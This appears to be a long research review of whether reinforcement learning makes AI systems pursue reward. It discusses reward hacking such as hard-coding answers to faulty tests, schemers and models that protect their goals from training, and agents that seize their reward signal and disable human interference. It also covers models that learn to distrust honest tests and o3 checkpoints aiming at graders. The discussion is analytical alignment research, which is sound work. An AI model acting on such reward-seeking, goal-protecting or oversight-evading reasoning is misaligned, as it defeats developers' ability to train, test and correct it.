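The coding model that does its tasks and rounds its numbers is close to a kludge. It has no habit for dealing with a new kind of faulty test, so it will do worse there than a fitness-seeker that can work out what the grader will accept. Varied training therefore again favours more general motives, though a separate motive for each grader may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of grader.

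This list doesn't include the motive that developers intend, because a model that only follows their instructions loses reward wherever the grader is wrong. That motive could still survive because, according to the post, training probably won't push behaviour all the way to the highest possible reward, and what a model learned in pretraining may still matter. Developers can also change the instructions to match the grader, a method called *inoculation prompting*. If they tell the coding model that it may exploit faulty tests in this exercise, an obedient model no longer loses the 20 points.

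Training might also change what a model believes without changing its motive. Suppose a model loses reward because it didn't hard-code the answer to a faulty test. The update could make it want to pass tests by any means, or it could make it believe that its developers wanted the answer hard-coded. The two resulting models would behave the same in training. Developers could later stop the model with the mistaken belief by convincing it that they don't want hard-coded answers, but a model that wants to pass by any means would still have a reason to write them.

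The post acknowledges that its approach will predict poorly if early events have lasting effects. For example, an AI caught and penalized a few times for one trick may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, from May 2026, adds that the model leaves out the effects of an AI's own reflection on its motives, which may be among the most important influences.

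### Reward-seekers and their near relatives

*Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that reward-seekers have no special advantage even among fitness-seekers. The usual case for reward-seeking is that reward is a simple goal that works across all of training and needs no further reasoning about a distant aim, but some nearby goals also have these properties.

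An agent might want a high return on its current action rather than a high reward for the whole episode. Both lead to the same behaviour if the model gets one reward at the end of an episode, as is common for language models, and the trainers don't discount it, because every action in the episode then has the same return. They can lead to different behaviour when rewards arrive at several points and the trainers discount later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that brings a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of −3 twenty steps later has a return of about 0.64. That makes it attractive to an agent that wants a high return on that action, but not to one that wants the highest undiscounted total for the episode, because the action lowers that total by 2.

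Another possible goal is influence in deployment, when people put the AI to work. An AI with this goal would give up reward if doing so made developers more likely to use it. Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" that could distinguish it from a reward-seeker: developers truthfully offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful or useless. Suppose they offer the intelligent CoinRun player full reward for standing still, and it knows that they won't deploy a player that accepts. All of the players below get the coin in ordinary training:

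| What the player wants | If the coin is in the middle of the level | If it can earn full reward by standing still |
|---|---|---|
| To reach the right-hand end | Runs past the coin | Runs to the end |
| The coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Reward for this episode | Gets the coin | Stands still |
| Influence in deployment | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Power in the long term | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |

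The table applies to players that understand the rules and believe the offer. Moving the coin exposes only the player that wants to reach the end, and the offer exposes only the one that wants reward. Neither test distinguishes the player that wants the coin from the last two in the table, which behave well because they want developers to deploy them.

These tests also affect which motives survive, because developers select models for more than training reward. They run evaluations, discard models that behave badly and change the training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from May 2026, describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. Redwood Research warns that if developers repeatedly train against signs of fitness-seeking, they may get an AI that seeks influence or schemes. They may also get one that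 still wants reward but has learned not to believe the offer.

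## Whether an agent would avoid reward to keep its present goals

Turner also argued that a capable agent would stay away from its reward button on purpose. For the trash robot, the argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* goes roughly as follows:

1. Training first gives the robot a goal connected with its task, such as having the trash put away.
2. The robot becomes able to predict how rewards change it. It sees that if it pressed the button, training would make it press the button more in future.
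3. A robot that spends its time pressing the button leaves the trash on the floor.
4. The robot judges that future by its present goal, dislikes it and leaves the button alone.

The last step relies on an older argument by Bostrom and others that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to protect it, since an agent that stops wanting something will probably stop bringing it about. Writers on AI risk usually treat this as a danger, because such an agent might resist correction. Turner uses it to explain why an agent would not turn into a reward optimizer, though Pope remarked that the robot might still seize the button to stop anyone from changing its values. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading for the same reason. Someone who cares about dogs, for example, doesn't want to become a person who cares only about a pleasant signal in the brain.

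A robot that already wanted reward would protect that goal just as much, so the argument depends on the robot caring about the task first. *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?*, a LessWrong post written as a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, gives a reason to doubt that it would. In the post's example, a machine gives you a cookie whenever some random thing happens, such as a cloud passing overhead, and you come to want cookies rather than clouds. The pessimist concludes that an AI would likewise come to want its reward, or control over the people who give the reward.

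The comparison fits an agent that perceives its reward, as you taste the cookie, but the trash robot usually doesn't perceive its reward. A language model that sees a message that all its tests have passed is somewhere in between.

### The agent that stays honest

To make sense of Turner's view, a commenter wrote a story about an agent trained on human approval. Turner approved it with slight edits, although the commenter didn't offer it as their own view. The agent gets a reward of 1 if a person approves of what it does and 0 otherwise. Partway through training, honest and considerate behaviour has earned it a lot of approval, so it wants to be honest and considerate, and it has no equally strong wish to get approval by any means. It then becomes able to tell that training would also reinforce a successful trick. Because it doesn't want to become an agent that tricks people, it avoids tricks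 and actions that might lead to them.

The story gives two reasons why training wouldn't make the agent deceptive. Random exploration will rarely find a trick that requires several unusual actions. More intelligent exploration depends on what the agent considers worth trying, and this agent places a very low value on deceiving people.

The strength of the first reason depends heavily on how many unusual actions in a row the trick requires. Suppose the agent happens to take any particular unusual action 1% of the time, and training consists of 1.6 million episodes with one opportunity in each. The agent would find a trick that requires one such action about 16,000 times and a trick that requires three in a row once or twice, but it would have only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of ever finding one that requires five.

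A language model usually explores by sampling from its own probabilities, so its reluctance to deceive makes deception rarer in training. But its chance of tricking the person would have to be below one in 1.6 million for the same training run to contain less than one trick on average.

The story is most plausible when tricks for getting reward are clearly separate from ordinary good behaviour. Byrnes, who defended a similar argument, had in mind an agent that avoids unusual situations in which it could get reward without doing the task, as he avoids highly addictive drugs. With Finnveden's human raters, almost every answer presents the temptation, because adding a flattering first sentence is only a small change to an honest answer. To stay honest, the agent would have to notice thousands of small temptations and turn down a little approval each time.

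Daniel Filan, who interviews AI safety researchers on a podcast, doubted the story for another reason. He thought training in a complicated environment should also reinforce a habit of trying new things in case they turn out well. This habit, he thought, would push the agent towards subtle manipulation, just as someone who reads enough about social tricks will probably become a bit of a scammer, even if they like people.

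Turner replied that the habit would become more selective over time, so that the agent would try new things unless they were obviously going to damage its values. He is curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime. He suggested that when people notice their values getting worse, the experience is probably unpleasant and works as a punishment, which teaches them to explore more carefully. (He wasn't confident that this would carry over to AI.)

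This part of the reply is weak for the agent in the story. A person's own brain may punish them for regret, but the agent's reward comes from its trainers, who will approve of a trick they haven't noticed. Unless they detect the change in the agent's values, they give it a reward of 1 when Turner's explanation requires a punishment.

### The blueberry in the maze

Turner gave another example in reply to Christiano. An agent has received a reward of 1 for each raspberry it found, and it now cares about raspberries. It comes to a maze containing a blueberry that gives a reward of 100. If the agent can predict that training would turn it into a blueberry-seeker if it got the blueberry, it has a reason to stay out of the maze, because a blueberry-seeker will collect fewer raspberries. If it stays out, the learning algorithm can't reinforce getting the blueberry, because the agent never got it.

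Jacob Cannell, another commenter, called this a "bizarre combination" of abilities. An agent that can predict how future rewards will change it can also predict the rewards, and Cannell thought any sensible model-based agent would then go for the blueberry unless something else outweighed it. Cannell was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would do so. Each new high-scoring plan EfficientZero discovers is like the blueberry, and it would never learn to play well if it avoided such plans.

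Cannell is right that the two kinds of prediction usually go together, but predicting a reward of 100 doesn't make an agent want it. Turner's agent ranks futures by how many raspberries they contain, whereas EfficientZero's designers built it to rank plans by predicted reward. Cannell would probably win the bet, but we would learn little from the result about an agent that a policy-gradient method had trained to like raspberries. Turner answered that people noticed how vices become habits long before anyone knew about the brain's reward system, so an agent could foresee the danger in a similarly rough way. He said he wasn't sure how often an agent would avoid the blueberry.

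Avoidance is also fragile when engineers score several attempts at the same task against one another. Suppose 15 attempts stay out of the maze and earn 1 each, while one wanders in and earns 100. If the program subtracts from each reward the average of the other 15, the blueberry attempt scores 99 and each raspberry attempt scores −6.6. After a single slip, training pushes the agent towards the blueberry and away from what it did in the other 15 attempts. If all 16 attempts stay out, every score is zero, so these attempts don't change the agent's preference.

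Protecting a goal can even be a reason to take the blueberry. One commenter pointed out that the earlier paper van Merwijk co-wrote seems to predict this. On that view, an agent that wants raspberries and knows it is in training should collect the blueberry so that training doesn't change what it wants. Carlsmith's schemers reason in a similar way. Byrnes attributed the difference to how the agent learns. He thought the paper was mostly about updates at the end of each episode, somewhat like evolution, while he was imagining an agent that learns continually as it acts, like a person who could get hooked on a drug.

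The commenter then suggested a more general rule. If training keeps or discards whole policies, an agent preserves its goal by scoring as high as it can. If training strengthens particular parts of a policy, the agent should earn reward only for things it already values. Policy-gradient training doesn't fit either description neatly. It changes one network a little at a time, and a reward for picking up the blueberry could strengthen a preference for blueberries, the plan to protect raspberries, or both. An agent would have to know a lot about its own training to tell which choice protects its goal, and a wrong guess could cause the change it was trying to prevent.

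### What people do about drugs

Much of the evidence for Turner's argument comes from people. Unlike the learner in the value-iteration example, people mostly don't cross the world for a drug, even if it would be extremely rewarding. This is evidence about AI only if AI and people learn in similar ways. In an interview with Filan (2023), Pope argued that they do, because both brains and language models learn mainly by predicting what comes next, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning to direct what they have learned. Christiano thought too much else goes on in human brains for the comparison to show much.

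Even if Pope is right, people's behaviour is mixed evidence. One commenter noted that some people do travel abroad for easier access to drugs. Turner accepted that some people strongly value reward for its own sake, and called this the strongest remaining evidence that an AI could too. He thought the possibility was worth keeping in mind, but did not consider it the default outcome.

Gray put more weight on the addicts. He thought that many people avoid heroin because they have heard others condemn addiction, and that this is "not a strategy that scales to superintelligence". Turner wasn't so sure, because he thought developers could tell an AI early in training how pressing the button would change its values, which would be useful advice to an AI with almost any goal. He also drew some hope from how much people differ in their attraction to heroin. If ordinary differences matter that much,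 designers who understood their causes might need only modest changes to make the attraction negligible.

Neither of them could learn much about goal protection from the heroin example, because people have many other reasons to refuse heroin, such as the risk of dying, losing their job or going to prison. Cannell had another explanation, that people's long-term plans aim mostly at keeping their power to act, which drugs tend to reduce. A robot that seized its button might not lose any power.

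Coffee is a better test in some ways. People who start drinking it often know they will come to crave it, and many don't mind. Pope said in the interview with Filan that people want to go on being good, but that a programmer might happily take a pill that made them better at JavaScript than at Python, even if Python is their stronger language now. People seem to protect the parts of themselves they care about and let the rest change. An AI might likewise defend its honesty against an obvious bribe but accept a growing fondness for high scores, as many coffee drinkers accept their craving.

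### From means to end

An agent that protects its goals may still find reward useful. High scores might persuade developers to keep it running, so it could go on putting trash away. Turner's prediction allows this, since it concerns agents that value reward intrinsically. Richard Ngo objected that the line between wanting something as a means and wanting it for itself is fuzzy, at least in people. He argued that if everyone agrees reward will probably become a strong means to an agent's ends, that is already some reason to think it could become an end as well. He said Turner would have to show that the two kinds of value arise in very different ways.

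Policy-gradient training gives Ngo's point some support, because the update after a high score doesn't depend on why the agent wanted the score. If the agent considers what will score well in every task but considers its original goal in only a few, training will reinforce thinking about the score far more often than thinking about the goal. Eventually the agent might think about the score out of habit, even where a high score no longer helps with anything else.

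An agent with enough foresight could guard against this too, but the change would be gradual, with no single button press to refuse, and preventing it would mean giving up a useful strategy. Ngo's argument doesn't show that means generally turn into ends, since people use umbrellas all their lives without valuing them for their own sake. But it does weaken Turner's last step, because an agent could refuse the button and still drift towards wanting reward.

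### What the agent has to know, and when

A fairly simple robot can acquire a habit of putting trash away. To refuse the button for Turner's reason, it also needs to understand how training works, predict what a particular reward would do to it, and control its exploration well enough to act on that prediction. It has to do all this before it learns to exploit its reward. Turner's remedy is to keep the button out of reach until the robot can do this, which he compares to keeping cocaine out of the crib until children can understand addiction. That works for a physical button, but a language model's grader scores every episode from the first.

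A language model gains general knowledge about training early, during pretraining, but it is harder for the model to predict which of its own goals an update would change. Pope said in 2023 that GPT-4, then one of the most capable language models, was much worse than people at introspection, and he didn't expect deep learning systems in general to be good at it.

Pretraining also reverses the order in Turner's argument, where the robot cares about trash before it learns about training. A language model knows about training before it receives any reward. Any goal it has to protect at that point must come from the text it has read or from example answers that developers gave it. In a later comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner wrote that he had become less attached to predicting which values would form in a network and making sure reward wasn't among them. He thought the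 most important systems would be language models combined with tools and other software. He no longer expected the networks themselves to be agents, and a network without lasting goals would have no reason to avoid the button.

Researchers could test the argument by offering a model an easy way to exploit its grader. In some trials they would truthfully tell it that training will reinforce whatever it does, and in others that nobody will train on the result. A model that just dislikes cheating should refuse equally often in both. A model that protects its goals should refuse more often when its choice will affect training, unless it thinks a high score would protect them better. Asking the model for its reasons would help distinguish these cases, though it might not report them accurately.

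The researchers would also need to repeat the test throughout training, reinforcing any exploits that occur, to see whether the refusals last. The timing matters most because if a model begins to protect its goals only after it has learned to exploit its grader, a high score may already be one of those goals.

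## Agents that plan, and the case that reward becomes their goal

A model-based agent that ranks its plans by reward has to predict reward, so it matters little that the policy never receives the reward during training. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, and two co-authors argued that an advanced planner would find out whether it could get reward by seizing control of the reward signal. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued that even a model-free algorithm can train a network that plans for reward. These are the two strongest defences of the view Turner attacked, that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers.

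### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealized agent that learns its goal from its observations. Cohen explained the paper's main example on the Hear This Idea podcast, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In it, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that truthfully measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Nobody can give the agent a ready-made model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions change the number.

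The box removes the usual worry that the designers have chosen a bad measure, but the agent can still explain its past rewards in two ways. Its reward is the number the box displays under the *box hypothesis*, and the number the camera sees under the *camera hypothesis*. (Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model, because the box is further from the agent's computation than the camera.) If nothing has ever come between the camera and the box, both hypotheses fit every reward so far.

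An agent that believes the box hypothesis will try to improve the world, while one that believes the camera hypothesis will try to control what the camera sees. The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.8. It will get a reward of 1, which refutes the box hypothesis. No experiment can refute the camera hypothesis instead, because a number on the box becomes a reward only if the camera sees it. In the paper's general terms, the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a large reward because something in the world satisfied them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

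Ring and Orseau assumed that their agent had already explored enough to be confident that it could rewrite its reward. Cohen's argument gives the agent a reason to explore whether it can. He and Hutter had described this reason in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), where the agent is uncertain whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or on the number somebody enters at a keyboard in Oxford. An ideal Bayesian agent gains from trying wireheading because it can adapt its strategy to the result.

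A small calculation shows how little suspicion the agent needs. Suppose it earns 0.8 a step by improving the world, gives the camera hypothesis a probability of $p$, and can test it by giving up the reward for one step. If the hypothesis is true, the agent will earn 1 at every later step (leaving aside the cost of keeping control of the camera). With $H$ steps left, testing has the higher expected total when

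$$(H-1)(0.8+0.2p) > 0.8H \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{4}{H-1}.$$

With 1,001 steps left, the test is worthwhile if $p$ is above 0.4%. With five steps left, it is never worthwhile, because $p$ would have to exceed 1.

### The six assumptions

Cohen restates the paper's assumptions in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he wrote for a prize competition. Slightly reworded, they are:

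1. A sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about how its unknown environment works at least as well as a human would.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty will probably understand the costs and benefits of learning, and act rationally on that understanding.
3. An advanced agent probably won't have a large inductive bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal, such as reward, and in favour of the goal that people want it to learn.
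4. Experiments that separate these two hypotheses are possible, and they cost little according to both.
5. If we can't conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if it is possible to win.

An inductive bias is a learner's built-in preference for some explanations over others that fit the same data. Under assumptions 1 to 4, the agent holds up the sheet of paper. Assumptions 5 and 6 concern what it does next. People would switch off an agent they caught covering its camera, so the agent can keep its reward at 1 for long only by making them unable to interfere. Cohen adds that it would keep using resources to make its reward very slightly safer, for example by building defences against comets. The University of Oxford's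 *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an outcome in which the agent outcompetes people for energy and leaves none for growing food.

Assumption 3 depends most on the circumstances. Cohen expects it to fail for a program that has only ever seen chessboards, because the idea that reward comes from winning at chess is much simpler than the idea that a computer on some planet simulates chess games and records the results in a memory cell. Suppose the agent, like AIXI, halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit of length. If the hypothesis about the signal is 30 bits longer than its rival, it starts out about a billion times less likely, and the test in the calculation above is worthwhile only when more than four billion steps remain. If it is 8 bits longer, about a thousand steps are enough.

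Cohen expects the difference to be small for an agent that does valuable work in the real world, because such an agent needs a detailed model of people, computers and cameras anyway. One of the podcast's hosts suggested that the designers could hold up sheets of paper themselves during training and signal that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the camera hypothesis would need only a small addition, such as "unless somebody is pressing the button that cancels rewards". He thought that enough such tricks might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and said he would like people to study this.

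Designers can also break other assumptions on purpose. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards breaks assumption 4, as in the case with five steps left. Cohen and Hutter's 2020 paper describes a pessimistic agent that breaks assumption 2. It judges each plan by the lowest reward it would expect under any hypothesis it finds plausible. One of these hypotheses is that its reward depends on the operators' satisfaction. Seizing the keyboard would not satisfy them, so the agent expects little reward from it and doesn't try.

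Cohen gives deliberately optimistic odds for a world in which at least ten groups run very advanced agents without trying to avoid the assumptions. He gives a 40% chance that assumption 2 fails for at least 40% of these agents, a 25% chance that assumption 3 fails for at least 35% of them, and a 30% chance that assumption 4 fails for at least 30% of them. But he gives only a 10% chance that *every* such agent breaks at least one of the six assumptions.

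These are one person's estimates, and existing systems give some reason to think that assumption 2 normally fails. A typical model-based learner trains one network to predict reward from what it observes, rather than keeping a list of rival hypotheses, so it makes a single guess about the reward when a sheet of paper is in front of the camera. An agent with only one guess lacks the motive Cohen describes for running a test, though it might find the trick by chance or happen to guess that reward depends on what the camera sees. Cohen answers that an agent can hardly become extremely competent without deciding rationally what to find out.

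The agent must also keep learning. Cohen accepts that an agent can't run the experiment once it has stopped learning, but expects learning during deployment to be so useful that few developers will give it up without a good reason.

### Predicting reward without pursuing it

In the essay, Cohen replied to critics who shared Turner's view that an agent can earn a great deal of reward without aiming at it. He accepted this for chess, where aiming to win is enough. But he described an agent that is repeatedly given new video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds to learn what earns reward, then act on what it has learned. One critic answered that it could do this the way people do, by starting with expectations about what counts as success in a game and updating them. Cohen thought this amounted to deliberately optimizing reward, because reward is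 the measure of success here. He added that an agent that had found this strategy effective in new games would also try it elsewhere and find it effective there.

A commenter on the essay compared the agent to a monk. The monk can work out that a narcotic would feel more rewarding than any meditation and that taking it would make them want more, and can refuse it for that reason. So the monk forms the hypothesis that assumption 1 requires but does not act on it.

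Cohen replied that he had meant assumption 1 to imply that the agent deliberately models where its reward comes from, and regretted that the wording didn't make this clear. He also thought it didn't matter whether the agent wants reward for its own sake. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, we could predict his arrest without knowing his deeper reasons, and we can likewise predict what an agent will do if it is trying to maximize its reward. The commenter pointed out that the monk also models where reward comes from but isn't seeking reward. According to another comment, somebody who plays a video game for a high score usually doesn't want points from cheating. Such a player behaves like a reward maximizer only if "reward" means the points they would have got honestly.

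The critics are right about assumption 1, which concerns what the agent believes. The Snowden comparison presupposes that the agent would make the attempt, which is what they dispute. Cohen's conclusion also requires that the agent treat its observations of reward as evidence about what its goal *is*. His idealized agent does this by construction. But an agent that already wants raspberries can use reward as evidence about many other things, such as where raspberries grow or what its trainers like, and still want raspberries.

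Cohen narrowed the gap in the interview. If he says a chess program believes its reward comes from winning, and someone else says it just wants to win, he thinks "we're saying the same thing". He prefers his wording because it makes clear that the program needs an enormous inductive bias towards that belief. In those terms, Turner predicts that training will often produce such a bias. Cohen compares the bias to dogmatism and expects dogmatic agents to be less capable. But the comparison treats a goal as a belief that evidence should be able to change. A parent who would refuse a drug that felt better than seeing their child, for example, isn't ignoring evidence about what the drug does.

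Some proposed designs build in a bias of this kind. After presenting their two formulas for choosing with reward or with utility, Everitt and Hutter proposed *value reinforcement learning*, in which the agent uses the reward signal to learn a utility function. They also constrained its actions to remove the incentive to wirehead, without requiring anyone to list which actions count as wireheading.

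An agent of this kind still has to learn its utility function from evidence, and a reward is as ambiguous for it as for Cohen's agent. But unlike Cohen's agent, it can consider only the utility functions on a list that people have to write in advance. That list is a very large inductive bias. If it includes "the operators are satisfied" but not "somebody typed a 1", no experiment will make the agent care about what was typed.

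Like Christiano, Cohen doubted that people are good evidence about reinforcement learners. His reason was that many human drives are innate. The person who gave the monk example replied that Cohen had misread the theory behind Turner's essay, which includes hard-coded reward circuits and gives a large role to learning by prediction. The correction is fair, but innate drives still make people an uncertain guide to a network that has none.

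His argument about evolution is a stronger objection to Turner. Evolution selects only on lives that people have actually lived, and sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. A training program with a learned model of the world can also test a policy in imagined situations and correct it where an old habit no longer earns reward. This weakens Turner's argument from exploration. A robot that presses its button once in 10,000 episodes will probably not press it in 1,000 real ones. But if the program also runs 100,000 imagined episodes with the same policy, the robot should press the button in about ten of them. Training will reinforce those presses if the model predicts that they bring reward, even though the robot has never touched the real button.

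### A network that learns to follow the reward

Branwen's objection applies even to policy-gradient methods, about which Turner makes his strongest claim in a later note. In Branwen's example, an engineer uses REINFORCE to train a simple network to choose between two arms of a slot machine, only one of which pays. The network has no input, so it can only learn a fixed preference, and it learns to pull the left arm. After training, somebody swaps the arms. The network keeps pulling the left one and earns nothing.

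More training would shift the network toward the other arm, but slowly. Suppose the good arm gives a reward of 1 on 70% of pulls and the bad arm on 30%, and the network is pulling the left arm 99% of the time when the swap happens. With the exact gradient and a learning rate of 1, it takes about 140 updates before the network is as likely to pull the right arm as the left. If somebody then swaps the arms back, the network needs further training to reverse this change.

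The engineer then uses the same algorithm to train a *recurrent* network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. This network receives the rewards for its earlier pulls as input, and the arms swap from time to time during training. After training, its parameters no longer change, but it still adapts. When the arms swap, it pulls the wrong arm a few times, perhaps five, and then switches to the right one.

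A good statistician would need about five failures in a row before switching arms. Suppose the odds are 50 to 1 against a swap having just happened. The left arm fails 30% of the time if it is still the good one and 70% of the time if it has become the bad one, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 7/3. The probability of a swap is about 37% after four failures in a row and about 58% after five, which makes the other arm the better choice. (This ignores the chance of another swap in the meantime.) If the engineer adds an input that indicates which arm currently pays, the network can learn to switch arms without a single failure.

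REINFORCE does no planning and has no model of slot machines, yet it has trained a network that behaves as if the network had such a model. Branwen concludes that an algorithm that doesn't optimize reward by planning may still train policies that do. He gives evolution as another example, since it can't plan but produced people who can, for instance when they try to win at Go.

This is correct, so the simplicity of PPO is not enough to defend Turner's prediction. The Go example doesn't show more than that, because a person can plan to win at Go without planning to maximize their brain's reward signal.

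It is harder to say whether the recurrent network *wants* reward. Branwen mentions that a rule that needs much less computation could replace it. The rule pulls the same arm again if recent rewards add up to more than some threshold, and otherwise pulls the other. It also switches arms after a run of failures, but it would be strange to say that it wants anything. Turner's choice test for a reward optimizer doesn't apply either, because the game has no task apart from getting reward.

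A third arm would help if pulling it put a 1 on the input where the network normally sees its reward, but added nothing to the reward used in training. A network that had this arm throughout training would learn to leave it alone, because pulling it earned no reward. A network that encountered it only after training would probably keep pulling it, because it had learned to repeat whatever is followed by a 1. The second network would appear to be wireheading, much as Cohen's agent does with its camera, but it might just be applying the threshold rule where it no longer works.

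Language models have a similar ability when they work on long tasks. A model that runs its code, reads that a test has failed and tries something else is adapting without any change to its parameters. It might be aiming for working code, passing tests or reward, because knowing that a test failed is useful for all three.

### How much of the choice comes from search

Turner allows that a trained system can plan for reward. In exchanges with Branwen and others, he turned his earlier guess about search into the condition that most of the system's optimization must come from explicit search on the reward itself. He thinks AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, does not meet this condition, while Branwen thinks it obviously does.

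AlphaZero chooses its moves with *Monte Carlo tree search*. It simulates many continuations of the game, and at each step of a simulation picks the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a)+u(s,a).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached so far by playing $a$ in position $s$, and $u(s,a)$ is a bonus that favours moves it has rarely examined. The only reward is for the final result of the game. A simulation usually stops long before then, and a neural network estimates how likely the position it has reached is to lead to a win.

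Turner thinks this network learned from past games what good positions look like. It may respond to winning chances or to something that went along with winning, such as captured pieces, and a search that relies on its estimates will favor the same things. He also points out that AlphaZero still plays extremely well without the search. Branwen replies that more search corrects the network's mistakes. If the network overrates a capture and the search finds that the capture loses the game, AlphaZero won't make it. Such programs are known for giving up pieces or territory when they are ahead, because a narrow win counts as much as a big one. Branwen considers the network a cache, a store of ready answers that saves the search time.

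Each description suits a different part of the game. With 30 possible moves in every position, there are 810,000 sequences of four moves and about 590 trillion sequences of ten. AlphaZero examines only the most promising ones, but early in the game almost all of these end in an estimate by the network. Near the end, the search reaches real wins and losses, which replace the estimates.

In tasks where reward arrives along the way, a planner can score a plan by adding up the rewards it predicts for the next $k$ steps and then using a learned estimate for everything later:

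$$\text{score}=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r_t+\gamma^k\,\hat v(s_k).$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, and $\hat v(s_k)$ is the estimated value of the situation the plan leads to. Their shares of the score roughly measure what Turner has in mind. If the reward is the same at every step and $\gamma=0.9$, the predicted rewards make up about 41% of the score in a five-step search and more than 99% in a 50-step search.

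But the share that comes from search can be a poor guide to whether an agent will seize its reward. Suppose the trash robot is standing next to its button and predicts a reward of 1 for every step it holds the button down. Even if it looks only five steps ahead and assigns no value to anything later, holding the button scores 4.1, while a good tidying robot's return was about 0.59. If $\hat r_t$ just counts the trash in the can, though, even a 50-step search gives the robot no reason to touch the button. So what $\hat r_t$ predicts matters as well as how far the robot searches. A network that learned $\hat r_t$ from ordinary sessions may associate reward with trash in the can or with a hand on the button, which is Cohen's ambiguity again.

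AlphaZero can't settle whether reward becomes a planning agent's goal, because it would play the same moves whether its goal was reward or winning. Its designers gave it the rules of the game, and its simulations contain a board and pieces but not the computer that keeps the score, so it can't evaluate a plan to change the score. Cohen prefers to call such programs examples of optimal control, because they don't have to learn how their environment works.

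Ring and Orseau's delusion box also attracted agents whose goal was something other than reward, and a strong search makes such shortcuts easier to find. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), ordinary actions may be harmless, but the options that score extremely well on an imperfect measure tend to involve wireheading or manipulation. A robot that ranks plans by how clean the floor looks to its image recognizer might find that the best plan is to tape a photograph of a clean floor over its camera.

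Engineers sometimes add a search for high reward on top of a language model. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes several answers, a second network trained to predict human ratings scores them, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. Suppose 1% of the model's answers contain a trick that the second network rates above any honest answer. A user who gets a single answer will see the trick 1% of the time, but a user who gets the best of 100 answers will see it about 63% of the time. The whole system selects strongly for predicted reward, even if the model that writes the answers is not aiming for a high score.

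### People as planners

People also plan with a model of the world, at least for important decisions, and their brains have a reward signal. If planning usually leads an agent to pursue reward, people should usually pursue that signal.

Byrnes thinks that learning within a human lifetime works roughly like model-based reinforcement learning, and that the brain's reward function strongly influences what people end up wanting. His argument that an agent might avoid rewards that would change its goals was about model-based planners, but he doesn't offer it as a reason to feel safe. He would be glad if agents could avoid wireheading for good, but he is very unhappy that they might stop their goals from changing before those goals are exactly what the programmers want.

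Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who has worked on dopamine and now writes about AI safety, thinks that people do optimize for reward but are bad at it. The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine seems to be a counterexample, because it would give people a simulated life full of wonderful experiences and they usually say they would refuse to enter it. Herd thinks they predict reward crudely, by picturing a few striking outcomes and roughly averaging how these feel, so a vivid picture of an abandoned family outweighs all the pleasure to come. A better reasoner would add up the rewards more accurately, so he expects smarter agents, including AI systems that plan, to pursue reward more strictly. Another participant in the discussion thought that any such effect must be weak, because some very rational and capable people give up reward when it conflicts with what they care about.

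Changing the offer could test Herd's explanation. If people refuse because they picture their family's grief, many more should accept when a perfect copy will take their place at home and nobody will ever know. If they still refuse, they are probably judging the two futures by something other than the pleasure in them, such as whether they are really with their family.

The choice also depends on what the person feels while making it. Someone may turn down the machine because the thought of leaving their life for it feels terrible now, even if they correctly predict that they would feel wonderful inside. Similarly, an agent that chooses by how it evaluates the thought of a plan can reject a plan that it accurately predicts would bring high reward. Herd's forecast fits an AI that adds up the rewards it expects to receive. Engineers who build a planner can decide whether it calculates that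 sum or evaluates the thought of the plan.

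## Evidence from trained language models

Engineers can build a planner that adds up predicted reward, but they don't decide what a language model trained by a policy-gradient method will pursue. Researchers have to find that out by experiment, and watching the model work usually isn't enough. Suppose one coding model pursues working code for its users and another pursues its grader's approval. Both write the same programs as long as the grader rewards exactly what users want. They behave differently only when they believe that the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

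### What a model writes about reward

Many language models reason in writing before they answer, and some of this reasoning mentions a grader. Turner doesn't think this settles what they want. In December 2025 he listed four possible explanations for a model that writes something like "to get higher reward, I should do X":

- The model uses "reward" loosely, to mean doing well.
- It repeats a pattern from its pretraining text, in which AIs reason about reward.
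- It wants reward as a means to some other goal.
- It wants reward for its own sake.

Only the last of the four would contradict the 2022 essay's prediction. If X is hard-coding the answer to a faulty test, all four lead to the same answer.

A model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues studied *checkpoints* of o3, copies that OpenAI saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. On tests meant to bring out reward-seeking, an early and a late checkpoint wrote about satisfying a grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but their final action seemed to aim at the grader in 39–42%. (Another language model did the labelling, and not very reliably.)

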